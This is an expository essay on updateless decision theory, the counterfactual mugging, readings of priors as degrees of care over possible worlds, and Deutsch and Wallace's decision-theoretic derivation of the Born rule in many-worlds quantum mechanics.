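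Suppose that just after the toss, a bystander who has also seen the result offers her an even-money bet of $100 on heads, but only if the coin landed tails. A policy of accepting would lose $100 in the tails world and change nothing in the heads world, so she declines, and she would decline at any odds. No single credence in heads explains both this choice and her paying Omega. If her bets reveal her credence, it is zero, but if she pays Omega because of her credence, it must be above 1/101, since 10,000 × *p* has to exceed 100 × (1 − *p*).

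A single degree of care explains both of the agent's answers: she gives the heads world half her concern throughout. That concern doesn't affect her answer to the bystander, which changes nothing in the heads world, but it does affect her answer to Omega, which makes a difference of $10,000 there. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes her decision as affecting a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, and the weights stay the same when she learns which one she is in.

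The payer's choice can also be described without care for other worlds. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* compares this kind of choice to cooperating with your past self. On that account, 0.5 was an ordinary credence before the toss, and the payer is keeping to a plan that was sensible then. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers commitments that an agent makes retroactively, as if from the time it came into existence, because it couldn't have thought through every possible commitment then. One could even describe the payer as caring only about the actual world, and in it only about doing the right thing, as defined by a fixed formula. The 0.5 is then a constant in that formula rather than a measure of how much she cares about the heads world.

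All these descriptions predict that she pays Nesov's Omega, but a change to the story makes it harder to explain her choice by appealing to a past self. Suppose the coin was tossed a million years ago, and that heads would have led Omega to make the sky green. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody could ever have given heads and tails equal credence. Benja Fallenstein argued in 2010 that one should therefore refuse to pay, but later took the opposite view.

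Fallenstein's reason for the change is that the choices of merely possible people can affect real ones. If the sky had been green, the blue-sky people would have been merely possible, yet Omega would still have based its payment on a prediction of what they would do. A merely possible person who reasons "I am conscious, so my world is the real one, so I'll refuse" costs the real people $10,000, and we can't arrange for only the real people to reason that way. This argument needs a prior that gives weight to the green-sky world, and how to choose one is a further problem, but no one has to have ever been ignorant of the color of the sky.

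### When updating makes no difference

Most decisions are unlike the mugging, and an updateless agent usually does exactly what an agent that conditionalizes would do. For example, the woman with the umbrella can choose a policy before she opens the curtains. The table shows how much each act contributes to the total, using the weights from the earlier example (0.24 for a dark sky and rain, 0.16 for dark and dry, 0.06 for clear and rain, 0.54 for clear and dry).

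| | If the sky is dark | If the sky is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.72 | 4.68 |
| Leave it | 1.60 | 5.40 |

The best policy is to take the umbrella if the sky is dark and leave it if the sky is clear. This uses the larger number from each column, for a total of 8.12. If she had opened the curtains first and conditionalized on a dark sky, her totals would have been 6.8 with the umbrella and 4.0 without it. These are the numbers in the dark column divided by 0.40, the weight of the dark-sky worlds, so taking the umbrella is still the better act.

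The general proof is equally short. Let *o*(*w*) be what the agent observes in world *w*, whatever its policy is. Assume that the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does after the observation it makes there. Then the score of a policy is:

*V*(*f*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × *u*(*w*, *f*(*o*(*w*)))

If we group the worlds by observation, the part of the sum for each observation *o* contains only one act, *f*(*o*), so the agent can choose the best act for each observation separately. Dividing that part by the total weight of the worlds in which the agent observes *o* gives the expected utility of the act after conditionalizing on *o*. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which act is best, so the two methods agree.

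In Dai's example of repeated observations, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent must state a probability of red before each draw. The score for each draw is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the color drawn. Dai's algorithm picks the policy with the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball is red. The agent never updates, yet its predictions match those Bayes's rule would give. The proof covers this case because each prediction affects only one term of the score, and only in worlds where the earlier draws went the same way.

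The assumption fails in the mugging, since the payoff in the heads world depends on what the agent does after seeing tails. This separates two properties that economists call dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Preferences are dynamically consistent if the plan that looks best in advance still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. They are consequentialist, in the technical sense used in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* (Galanis 2019), if they don't depend on past actions or on what would have happened in events that did not occur. Galanis notes that both properties are compatible with expected utility and Bayesian updating, and *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato 2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from one set of axioms. Omega's predictions create a dependence between events that such decision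 problems normally leave out, and an updateless agent responds by keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism.

### Updating as a loss of concern

If refusing to update looks like continued care, then updating should look like care that stops. Fallenstein worked out this converse reading. Normally we say that an observation shows some worlds to be impossible. Instead, we could say that the agent becomes indifferent to what happens in worlds where it doesn't exist as an observer with that evidence. It then chooses the policy with the highest value of:

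Σ *p*(*w*) × *m*(*w*) × *u*(*w*, *f*)

Here *m*(*w*) is 1 if the agent exists in *w* with its present evidence, and 0 otherwise. The prior never changes. If the agent's policy has no effect on *m*, this sum is the expected utility after conditionalizing, multiplied by a constant, so the agent chooses as it would if it had updated. In the mugging, *m* is 0 for the heads world, so paying scores −50, refusing scores 0, and the agent refuses.

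On this reading, the payer and the refuser agree about every fact, including how the coin fell. They differ in what they care about, and the refuser cares about fewer possible worlds after every observation. That would explain why an agent that updates might want to commit to a choice in advance, because it expects its values to change.

Fallenstein doesn't recommend having such values, partly because of cases where a policy affects whether the agent exists to make the choice. Suppose Omega wakes you in 2100 and hands you a button that will hurt you and do nothing else. Omega does this only if humanity is flourishing and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Say the two fates have equal prior weight, humanity's flourishing has a value of 1,000, and the pain has a value of −1.

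| | All worlds count | Only worlds where you hold the button count |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 499.5 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | 500 | 0 |

Pressing can't save humanity, so the sensible choice is to leave the button alone, as an updateless agent does. The agent with narrowed concern presses. It doesn't care about the flourishing world in which nobody gave it a button. An agent that asks what the world is probably like, given the button and its own policy, also presses, because pressing would be good news about humanity. (A causal decision theorist could avoid this by holding her credence about humanity fixed while comparing the two acts.)

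Treating probability as care also makes the zero point of the utility scale matter. In ordinary decision theory, adding 50 to every utility changes nothing. But suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button. An agent that assigns 0 to its own absence will press whenever its world is worth more than 0, so adding 50 to that world's value may change its choice. The probability and care descriptions match in everyday cases, but the care description must also specify how bad the agent considers not existing, which conditionalizing does not seem to require.

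### Whose money is it?

Demski disagrees with the many philosophers who would like to settle the dispute by saying that updateless theories are for finding the best policy and updating theories are for finding the best act. He prefers to judge a decision theory as a design, by how well the procedure does on average across the whole problem, including the half where the coin falls heads. On that measure, an agent that pays averages $4,950, compared with nothing for one that refuses.

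He also argues that we call a shark an agent because its many parts and decisions serve shared purposes. Its skin helps it glide through the water, its heart pumps blood, and it searches for food. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other, but advice to refuse on tails does, because it saves $100 in one world by giving up $10,000 in another.

This argument is persuasive if the decision-makers in the two worlds share a purpose, but a refuser can deny that they do. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), one participant says that they don't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one has problems to fix. Demski allows for this view by suggesting that an agent might specifically want utility in the real world, so that how the coin fell is partly a fact about what it should value. An agent would update on everything if it treated every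 fact this way, and on nothing if it were certain of its values. So his argument doesn't show that the refuser is irrational, but it does trace the disagreement to what she cares about, as the caring reading would.

The objection that payers serve worlds they know aren't actual is weaker in a symmetric version of the game. Omega now asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it fallen the other way. Someone who cares about both worlds gains $9,900 whichever world is actual, while someone who cares only about the actual world gains nothing. Someone who refuses in the original game may reply that she would pay in this one too, because if she knows she would decide the same way on heads and tails, her paying is good evidence that Omega is about to reward her. Raising the price on tails to $200 makes that inference less reliable, because the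 two decisions are no longer the same. An agent that cares about both worlds still gains $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails.

Other critics deny that inconsistency over time is a fault. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* draws on Brian Hedden's idea that "you" at different times are not a unified decision-maker. If so, the refuser has no more duty to carry out her earlier self's plan than to carry out a stranger's. In a 2004 defense of standard decision theory, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that disaster doesn't count against a rule if the rule leads to it only for agents who can't bind themselves. A refuser could use this argument too, since she would gladly have signed Nesov's contract. Meacham (2009) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it.

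The objection that troubles Demski most is about repetition. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, he imagines Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If it made sense to pay once, it makes sense to pay every time, so an updateless agent pays forever. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000, and many people who would have paid at first will feel foolish. Demski suggests that anyone who still feels comfortable should replace the coin with a digit of pi.

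An updateless agent can also give too much weight to worlds it will never see. Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone with a policy of updating. Suppose the agent's prior gives Lizard World a weight of 0.5 and splits the rest equally between heads and tails on Earth. A policy of paying Omega has an expected gain on Earth of 0.25 × $9,900, or $2,475. If the lizards offer more than $4,950 for refusing, the agent refuses, even though it has lived on Earth all its life. So the usual claim that updateless agents pay assumes a prior without worlds like Lizard World. Yet an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

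Demski proposes to fix this by letting the agent update eventually. It would stay updateless long enough to pay in ordinary muggings, but it would later update on each particular fact and stop paying for the old toss. He imagines a critic objecting that this throws away good reasons, because by the agent's own prior the heads world still matters as much as ever. Demski replies that this is a good reason only if the prior is a good one. He thinks we are still working out which prior we endorse, much as we are still working out what is right, and that an agent in this position should let its weights change as it learns.

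## How should care be spread over all possible worlds?

Demski's proposal makes sense only if one prior can be better than another. If priors are beliefs, a better prior is presumably closer to the truth, but a prior that measures care must be better for some other reason. People who think priors measure care disagree about what that reason is.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai finds something wrong with all four of his interpretations of the weights, each of which he had considered or held at some point.

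| What exists | What the weights measure | What troubles Dai |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Belief about which world it is | Which world gets to be real seems arbitrary. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would be very lucky to be alive. |
| All possible worlds | Belief about which one I am in | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favor one world, yet the weights can't all be equal. |
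| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real each world is | Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and we know nothing about the process that decides it. |
| All possible worlds | How much I care about each | What I care about seems arbitrary too, though perhaps values are allowed to be. |

The weights can't all be equal, because equal weights on infinitely many worlds can't be scaled to add up to 1. If every world on an endless list gets the same positive weight, however small, the total is infinite, and if every world gets zero, the total is zero.

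The best-known way to assign unequal weights is the universal prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It weights each world by the chance that a universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program) would produce that world if coin tosses determined its program. The first 100 tosses have a 1/2^100 chance of spelling out a given 100-bit program, so the world that program produces gets at least that much weight. A world whose shortest program is 20 bits longer gets roughly a millionth as much.

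But someone has to choose the machine, and Dai asks where the information in that choice came from. Matolcsi points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that some convoluted machine has Bigfoot built into its programming language, so "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program on that machine. Switching machines changes the weights by no more than a fixed factor, so unlimited evidence would eventually outweigh the choice of machine, but a person deciding whether to open a door has only limited evidence.

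Dai argues that we still face the problem of choosing a prior, even if evolution has built some knowledge into our genes and we may never start from ignorance. We can trust inherited expectations only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and then evolution needs a prior too. Dai prefers the fourth reading, but that doesn't settle how anyone should distribute their care.

### Caring more about simple worlds

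In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant answered that he cares more about simple worlds than about complex ones. Following the physicist Max Tegmark, he supposes that every mathematically possible world exists, but he denies that any of them exists more than the others.

He explains this in a dialogue about the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the dialogue, creatures have evolved in the grid, and one of them is working on a device that would wipe out everything there. One speaker hopes they survive. He still hopes so after hearing that nobody will ever see the result, and even that the simulation has stopped, because he cares about where the rules lead, whether or not a computer runs them. Then the speaker learns that these rules take millions of bits to write down. He still hopes the creatures survive, but much less, because he finds it more beautiful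 when interesting life comes from simple beginnings.

The other speaker objects that someone who merely cares about simple worlds won't expect to see simple things. The view's defender replies that he cares more about his actions in cases where he sees simple things, so he prepares for those cases, and he can't see how that differs from anticipation. This is close to Matolcsi's idea that anticipating an event means betting time on it.

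A second objection, which is harder to meet, is that if disorderly worlds exist just as much as orderly ones, it seems extraordinarily unlikely that we would be in a world as orderly as ours. Garrabrant answers that "unlikely" presupposes a measure over worlds, and he thinks there isn't one. This answer is consistent, but it dismisses the question without explaining why our world is orderly.

### How a weight of care can be mistaken

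Garrabrant's *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* tries to show that beliefs can be wrong even if the weights are values. Suppose he knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. In his terms, he cares nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails, though he isn't hoping for heads. You don't know about the bias, so you care about both equally, and he wants to be able to say that you are wrong.

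He borrows a distinction from ethics. People want terminal values for their own sake and instrumental values because they think these will get them something else. They can be wrong about instrumental values, as when someone wants a medicine that doesn't work. Similarly, a terminal belief is a basic weighting of worlds, and an instrumental belief is one you hold because you think your terminal beliefs imply it. Your 50% is an instrumental belief. It comes from a terminal belief in some form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, which leads you to expect this coin to behave like other coins. But you forgot that Garrabrant chose the coin for a thought experiment, so your terminal belief doesn't support the 50%, though the terminal belief itself can't be wrong.

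However, if you had no hint that the coin was unusual, 50% would follow correctly from the razor and your evidence. You would then have made no error by Garrabrant's definition, though most people would still say you were wrong about the coin. The distinction also doesn't settle disputes between terminal beliefs. When a reader asked about someone who cares only about universes where God exists, Garrabrant answered that if this person's idea of God is consistent, they should act as though God exists, and they are not objectively wrong.

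Another reader warned that anyone who confuses how likely something is with how much they want it will often lose at poker. A student deciding whether to study needs to know that studying would raise his chance of passing from 60% to 80%, and he can't learn that from how much he wants to pass. A defender of the view replied that probability and value remain distinct in cases like this because of cause and effect. He thinks people can treat one as the other only when they compare whole universes that can't affect each other. Garrabrant also keeps ordinary probabilities for logical uncertainty, such as doubt about a digit of pi.

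### Why not care only about easy worlds?

Dai told one commenter that a wishful-thinking prior wouldn't reflect what he cares about. The commenter objected that there are infinitely many worlds where everything goes his way without any effort, and asked why he should spend energy on the difficult ones. He also asked why he should favor worlds that obey Occam's razor over worlds where people get what they want in proportion to how much red body paint they wear.

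Dai thought the commenter had the psychology backwards, as if people thought wishfully by default and needed an argument to stop. In his view, wishful thinking is a fault in how people reason from their prior. Evolution gave us brains that reward us for expecting good things, even through bad reasoning, so we miscalculate what our own weights imply. That may well be true of most people, but it doesn't show that someone who really cared only about the easy worlds would be making a mistake.

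The commenter also remembered trying to get things by wishing when he was younger, and failing. He took this as evidence that he lives in a simple world, where wishing doesn't work. But an agent that cares about each world in proportion to its simplicity might describe its situation the same way.

In a blunter version of the objection, Garrabrant was asked why he hadn't walked into a casino and cared really hard about winning. He replied that one could equally ask why people don't change their values to be satisfied with whatever happens. He might be able to reprogram himself, but he doesn't want to, because that wouldn't help the worlds he cares about now.

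### One strange event

In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benja Fallenstein (posting as Benya, 2014) accepts most of Garrabrant's view but objects to how steeply he discounts complicated worlds. Some mathematical worlds match your life so far and then have purple pumpkins falling from the sky. Garrabrant can more or less ignore them because their programs are longer. Fallenstein imagines a milder disturbance, in which a bell rings and everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that all mathematical worlds exist and that there is no measure over them. If adding this event makes the program 100 bits longer, strict weighting by simplicity gives the world with the voice about 10^-30 times the weight of the same world without it. Fallenstein's intuition is that one odd event makes a world only a little less important.

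This affects what to do now. Fallenstein thinks Garrabrant is probably right that no world is more real than another, but isn't certain, and a mistake could be serious. One could act as if some worlds were more real than others, and adopt Garrabrant's view only if something like the voice occurred. If Garrabrant is right, this plan gets the best results only in worlds with such a strange event. Under strict weighting, those worlds hardly matter, so the plan would be silly. If they matter nearly as much as orderly worlds, it is a precaution that sacrifices little. Garrabrant replied that his first reaction had been the same, but that on reflection he might care about simplicity that much.

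Fallenstein also noticed that even a person who cares more about simple worlds can't tell whether they live in one. Suppose physicists find a very short program that fits every experiment. On another Earth, somebody has stopped orchids from evolving but otherwise left the laws of physics alone. The physicists there find the same program and assume that running it would produce them, but it would actually produce the Earth with orchids. Our own history might contain such an intervention too. A defender of Garrabrant's view can say that everyone should still act as if they live in the simple world, because the actions of the people who do live there matter most.

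Daniel Kokotajlo had tried to believe the same theory two years earlier, but was stopped by the argument that you can make any theory fit ordinary behavior if you can choose your weights. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In a big enough universe, infinitely many copies of him live in solar systems with such a teapot, and he can say that those copies count for more. Kokotajlo suspected that Garrabrant only wished he valued simplicity, because it would save his theory. He asked whether Garrabrant wouldn't be glad to go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that an objective measure existed and favored simple worlds.

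Garrabrant said that he would adopt the objective measure and would not count simplicity twice. Each world has one weight, which can be subjective or objective. He conceded that nothing objective separates his position from the teapot believer's. He compared this to killing, which he thinks is really bad, but not because he thinks so. Likewise, from his point of view, simple worlds matter more and would still matter more if he changed his mind. Kokotajlo's argument still counts against one defense of the theory. Suitable weights can make almost any theory recommend normal behavior, so it is no evidence for Garrabrant's theory that it does so. He needs independent reasons to think that no objective measure exists.

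### Are people in complicated worlds worth less?

Kokotajlo also called this kind of weighting "physics racism". A person in a universe whose program is 20 bits longer seems to count for a millionth as much, though their joys and pains may be just like ours.

Garrabrant denies that he favors anyone. Suppose every universe's program stands at the start of an infinite tape of 0s and 1s, and he cares about all tapes equally. A program of 10 digits begins one tape in 1,024, because the remaining digits can be anything. A program of 30 digits begins about one tape in a billion. Equal care for tapes therefore gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight. Critics also cannot appeal to the number of worlds of each kind. If there are infinitely many simple worlds and infinitely many complicated ones, one can match every simple world with a million complicated ones, or every complicated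 world with a million simple ones, without running out of either.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks equal weighting has an obvious meaning here, but a weaker defense of using tapes in particular. All the tapes that begin with the same complete program describe the same universe, so a critic can object that Garrabrant counts one universe many times. He has some sympathy for this objection, since a million copies of one good thing seem to him worth less than a million different good things. But he suspects that we form such intuitions by thinking about repetition within a single universe, and that they mislead us when we compare separate ones.

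Dai, who had helped to inspire the theory, was more cautious about it by then. In his comment on Fallenstein's post, he explains that the original case for the universal prior was only that it isn't too far from the right prior, whatever that is, as long as a computer could in principle calculate the right one. After enough observations, the two make nearly the same predictions. Our brains hold a finite amount of information, so our actual pattern of care can't be too far from some universal prior either. An agent that used one would therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if it had the wrong values.

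"Not too far" is less reassuring for care than for prediction. If two priors disagree by a factor of a million about some hypothesis, evidence can make up the difference, but an updateless agent that cares a million times too much about some world will keep doing so whatever it sees. Dai concluded that people should not adopt the universal prior as a standard of how much to care. He thought they first needed to understand what it means for a human being to have values at all, or for some values to be the ones they should have.

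### Caring about drama

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that the weights are values, but in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* he finds that simplicity gets only about 0.1% of his own care. Ranking worlds by how dramatic they are, with half his care going to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on, seems about as sensible to him as favoring simple ones. He also wants to make the best of all worlds even better and the worst a little less bad. He mostly wants happiness, not more drama, and the ranking determines where he wants it most.

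He thinks that people who start with a simplicity prior are cheating, because they find it appealing only after seeing what physics can explain. Suppose a voice from a burning bush tells you that this is the most just of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and gives an excellent explanation of why it contains evil. Would you ignore the voice because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds?

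Matolcsi calls his alternative Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. He divides his care among many distributions, each of which weights worlds and the moments within them. The share of care he gives a distribution caps the value available from it. Suppose he gives 2% to a distribution that covers all of space and time and favors earlier moments. Filling the whole universe with joy would be worth the full 2%. Raising the joyful share, as weighted by the distribution, from 0.2% to 0.3% would be worth 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. The cap would still be 2% if he learned that space holds a hundred times as many stars as he had thought.

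The ceilings protect Matolcsi from promises of infinite reward. He estimates that about 1 in 10,000 of his influence over what he values comes from acting as if an existing religion were true, and no description of heaven can raise that figure. But the ceilings also make each distribution's score behave like an average. In a distribution that covers only worlds with life, filling our galaxy with tolerable lives raises the score, even if it does nothing for people suffering elsewhere. So even someone who wants only to reduce suffering could have a reason to create more people. Matolcsi calls this the weirdest result of his framework and the one he is least comfortable with. One can avoid it by not giving worlds with life their own distribution.

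Matolcsi cares little about simplicity, but he doesn't live like a mystic, because what he can affect depends on what he sees. He has no probabilities to update, so he thinks in terms of a policy, such as "get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons". He has seen no dragons, and everything around him seems to follow simple laws. Someone in his position can affect the simple worlds directly. He could affect the most dramatic world only if a stranger story were true, perhaps one in which a deity there takes an interest in people from simple-looking worlds. He gives such stories the same 0.1% that he gives simplicity, then divides by four because they are unnatural.

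| | Share of his care | Relative ability to affect it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple worlds | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 0.1% × 1/4 | about 0.025% |

The products are in the ratio 4 to 1, so only about 20% of his influence goes to the worlds that have 99.9% of his care. He halves this to 10% because he seems to live at a crucial time if the world is simple, while a deity might be just as interested in a medieval peasant. Then he cuts it to 1% because he has little idea what would help the stranger worlds. For their sake he tries to become wiser and more virtuous, and thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents more often.

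Matolcsi admits that he made up the numbers. The 0.1% hardly matters, since it appears in both rows of the table and nearly cancels out. The result depends much more on the assumption that a deity in a dramatic world would be about as unlikely to care about simple physics as Matolcsi is. When a reader asked why these two likelihoods should be related, Matolcsi replied that both depend on how strange it is to value simple physics in particular. That is plausible, but if dramatic deities were ten times as interested in simple-looking worlds as he assumes, the 20% would become about 71%.

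He worries about this flexibility himself, because he could adjust the weights in any puzzle until he got the answer he wanted. He suggests testing the framework by having several people apply it separately to new puzzles and seeing whether they agree.

### Reality fluid, or no weights

People who still support Dai's third reading say that some worlds have more "reality fluid" than others, and usually that simple worlds have the most. One of them wrote in the discussion of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* that he would use the same simplicity weights as Garrabrant. He takes them to measure how real each world is, while Garrabrant puts them in the utility function. The two would act alike, but only the commenter can say that we find ourselves in an orderly world because most of reality is orderly.

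Matolcsi doubts that this explains much. If the far side of his room had very little reality fluid, he would not notice when he walked there. The theory also needs to weight moments within a world, and some versions give more weight to moments that a shorter description can pick out. A civilization could then make itself more real by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "beside the largest obelisk" is a short description. Someone who thinks of the weights as care can refuse to care more about that civilization because of its obelisk.

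*PSA*, a 2026 post, rejects both reality fluid and caring measures. It criticizes reality fluid for such results and for the arbitrary choice of machine. Its objection to caring measures is that what exists, or how likely it is, shouldn't depend entirely on what we want. It suggests using no measure. To predict what you will see next, you would count how often each possible next observation occurs across all the computations that could have led to your observations so far, and compare the totals.

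This fails with the usual mathematics of infinity, because infinity plus one is still infinity and all the totals are the same. The post draws on Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which assigns finer-grained values to infinite sums using the hyperreal numbers, a system that includes many different infinite quantities. As Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) explains, a sum of infinitely many twos is then twice as large as a sum of infinitely many ones. But specifying some of these numbers requires a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, and nothing determines which one to choose.

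The order of the sum also matters. Suppose infinitely many of the relevant worlds have rain tomorrow and infinitely many stay dry. If we list them as rain, dry, rain, dry and so on, half the total is rain. If we list the same worlds as rain, dry, dry, rain, dry, dry and so on, only a third is. The order therefore acts as a measure. *PSA* acknowledges the problem and raises the possibility that a universal Turing machine might supply a natural order, perhaps bringing back a preference for simplicity, but someone would again have to choose the machine. The proposal also leaves it unclear why we aren't Boltzmann brains, which form when scattered atoms come together by chance.

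A commenter objected that counting can't reproduce even the odds of a biased coin. For example, measuring a quantum bit that has been rotated by some angle has two possible results, and their probabilities may not be in any simple ratio. The reply was that a quantum multiverse is a single mathematical structure, and within it one should integrate over whatever measure quantum mechanics provides.

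## How does the Deutsch-Wallace proof get probabilities from preferences?

Quantum mechanics assigns weights to the branches of a multiverse, so an agent may not have to decide how much to care about each one. In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), the physicist David Deutsch argued that anyone who accepts the theory and has orderly preferences must bet according to those weights, even if they start with no concept of probability. The philosopher David Wallace has since reworked the proof several times, using different assumptions.

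### Amplitudes and branches

In quantum mechanics, a particle's quantum state assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. Amplitudes are complex numbers in general, but the examples here need only positive and negative real numbers. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is then the square of its amplitude.

Wallace (2026) explains in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* why a particle's quantum state doesn't just record our ignorance of where the particle really is. He uses an experiment in which atoms pass through two slits to reach a screen. Suppose that at one point on the screen the amplitude for arriving through each slit is 0.1. Squaring gives 0.01 for each slit, so if every atom used only one slit or the other, the total probability would be 0.02. But the amplitudes add before the squaring, so the probability is 0.2 squared, or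 0.04. At another point the amplitudes may be 0.1 and −0.1, which add to zero, so no atoms arrive there. Physicists call this interference.

The state of an isolated system changes by a deterministic law, the Schrödinger equation. Textbooks traditionally add that a measurement makes the state jump at random to a single result, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, leaves out the jump and applies the deterministic law to everything, including measuring devices and the people who read them. Suppose a device shows "up" when a particle's spin is up and "down" when it is down. If the particle is in a superposition, with some amplitude for each, the law puts the device and the person reading it into a superposition too. One part of the state then contains a person reading "up" on the device, and the other contains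 a person reading "down" on it.

A process called decoherence keeps these two parts from noticeably interfering. Light and air molecules bounce off the device differently depending on what it shows, so the difference quickly spreads into the surroundings, and the two parts then have almost no effect on each other. Each part, called a branch, behaves like an ordinary world with one result. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude. All the branches belong to a single possible world, because together they make up one complete history.

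### Two problems about probability

In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace (2002) separates two problems. The incoherence problem is how probability can make sense when every result occurs. The quantitative problem is why the probabilities, if there are any, should equal the squared amplitudes.

The second problem arises if we measure, say, 1,000 particles, each with a weight of 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. Every sequence of ups and downs occurs in some branch. Most sequences contain about 500 ups, but nearly all the weight belongs to sequences with about 900. Experimenters see about 900, so many-worlds theorists need a reason to use weight instead of counting sequences. Some of them pointed out that the total weight of the branches with the wrong frequencies shrinks towards zero as the measurements continue. But Wallace (2005) observes in *Quantum Probability from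 Subjective Likelihood* that this argument is circular if it assumes that we can ignore branches with very little weight.

Deutsch approaches both problems through preference. He asks how a rational person would bet on measurements, and in effect takes the Born rule to mean that such a person acts as if it were true. A bet makes sense even if every result occurs, because the bettor can weigh a gain for some future selves against a loss for others. Wallace at first thought the proof also needed an account of how someone could be uncertain about branching, but his later versions rely only on the bettor's concern for their future selves.

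### Deutsch's proof

In Deutsch's games, a player who knows a particle's quantum state receives a payment that depends on the result of measuring the particle. Payments are in units of utility, since an extra dollar usually matters less to people the more money they have. The value of a game is the guaranteed payment that the player considers equally good. Deutsch makes four main assumptions about how a rational player values games.

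| Assumption | What it requires | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Someone whose preferences go round in a circle |
| Additivity | Two separate payments are worth as much as one payment of their sum | Someone who values a second prize less after winning the first |
| Substitutability | Replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the game's value unchanged | Someone who values a small game less when it is a prize in a larger one |
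| Zero-sum rule | The values of the two sides of a bet add up to zero | Someone who would pay to avoid either side |

Suppose up and down have equal amplitudes, and a game pays 10 for up and 4 for down. Call its value *V*. The banker receives −10 for up and −4 for down, so by the zero-sum rule the banker's side is worth −*V*. If the banker also gets 14 whatever happens, the banker receives 4 for up and 10 for down, and by additivity this is worth 14 − *V*. But this is the original game with up and down swapped, and since their amplitudes are equal, the swap makes no difference to the state. So 14 − *V* equals *V*, and *V* is 7. The player values the game as if each result had a probability of 1/2, although none of the assumptions involves probability.

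*A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) compares this to the old idea that the faces of a die are equally probable because the die is symmetrical. In a single deterministic world, something about the throw must break the symmetry for the die to land on one face rather than another, but nothing has to break it if every result occurs.

A game with four equal branches is two of these games inside a third, so by substitutability its value is again the average of its payments. The same goes for 8, 16 and so on. Now suppose a game has three equal branches that pay 0, 3 and 9, and call its value *v*. Add a fourth equal branch that pays *v*. The original game and the new branch are both worth *v*, so the enlarged game is too. But the enlarged game has four equal branches, so its value is also the average of its payments, (0 + 3 + 9 + *v*)/4. This equals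 *v* only if *v* is 4, the average of 0, 3 and 9.

Now suppose that up has a weight of 2/3 and down a weight of 1/3, and the game pays 10 for up and 4 for down. The amplitudes are about 0.816 and 0.577. In the up branch, the experimenter measures a second particle with two equally weighted results, which splits the branch in two. Each half has an amplitude of 0.816 × 0.707, or 0.577, the same as the down branch, so there are now three equal branches. Deutsch makes the second measurement part of the game by adding a side bet that pays 1 in one of the up halves and −1 in the other, and so is worth nothing overall. The three branches pay 11, 9 and 4, which average 8. The Born rule gives the same value, 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 4. Any other pair of fractions works the same way, with more branches.

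In this proof, the squares in the Born rule come from the physics. The Schrödinger equation keeps the total of the squared amplitudes constant, so when a branch splits, its parts have the same total weight as the original. The unsquared amplitudes don't keep the same total. If a branch with amplitude 0.816 splits into two with amplitude 0.577 each, those two add up to about 1.155.

A weight such as 1/√2, or 0.7071…, is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no number of equal branches will match it exactly. Deutsch bounds it between fractions. Suppose a game pays 10 with this weight and nothing otherwise. Turning a small part of the winning branch into a losing one reduces the winning weight to 0.707. This can't improve the game, so the original is worth at least 7.07. Turning a small part of the losing branch into a winning one raises the winning weight to 0.708, so the original is worth at most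 7.08. Finer fractions bring these bounds closer together, leaving 7.071… as the only possible value.

### When are two bets the same?

The swap in Deutsch's first step needs more support than he gave it. His notation labels each result by its payment, so it doesn't distinguish swapping the payments from swapping the results. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, objected that the proof contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. The mathematician Richard Gill, in *On an Argument of David Deutsch*, identified two missing assumptions. One is that rotating a particle before measuring it gives the same odds as leaving it alone and rotating the device the other way. The other is that relabeling a device's readings is equivalent to measuring a quantity with the new labels, even if two readings end up with the same label. Gill considers both uncontroversial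 as physics. But he notes that, given the second, one could derive the Born rule from a theorem Andrew Gleason proved in 1957, so Deutsch's proof becomes an easier proof of that theorem from stronger assumptions.

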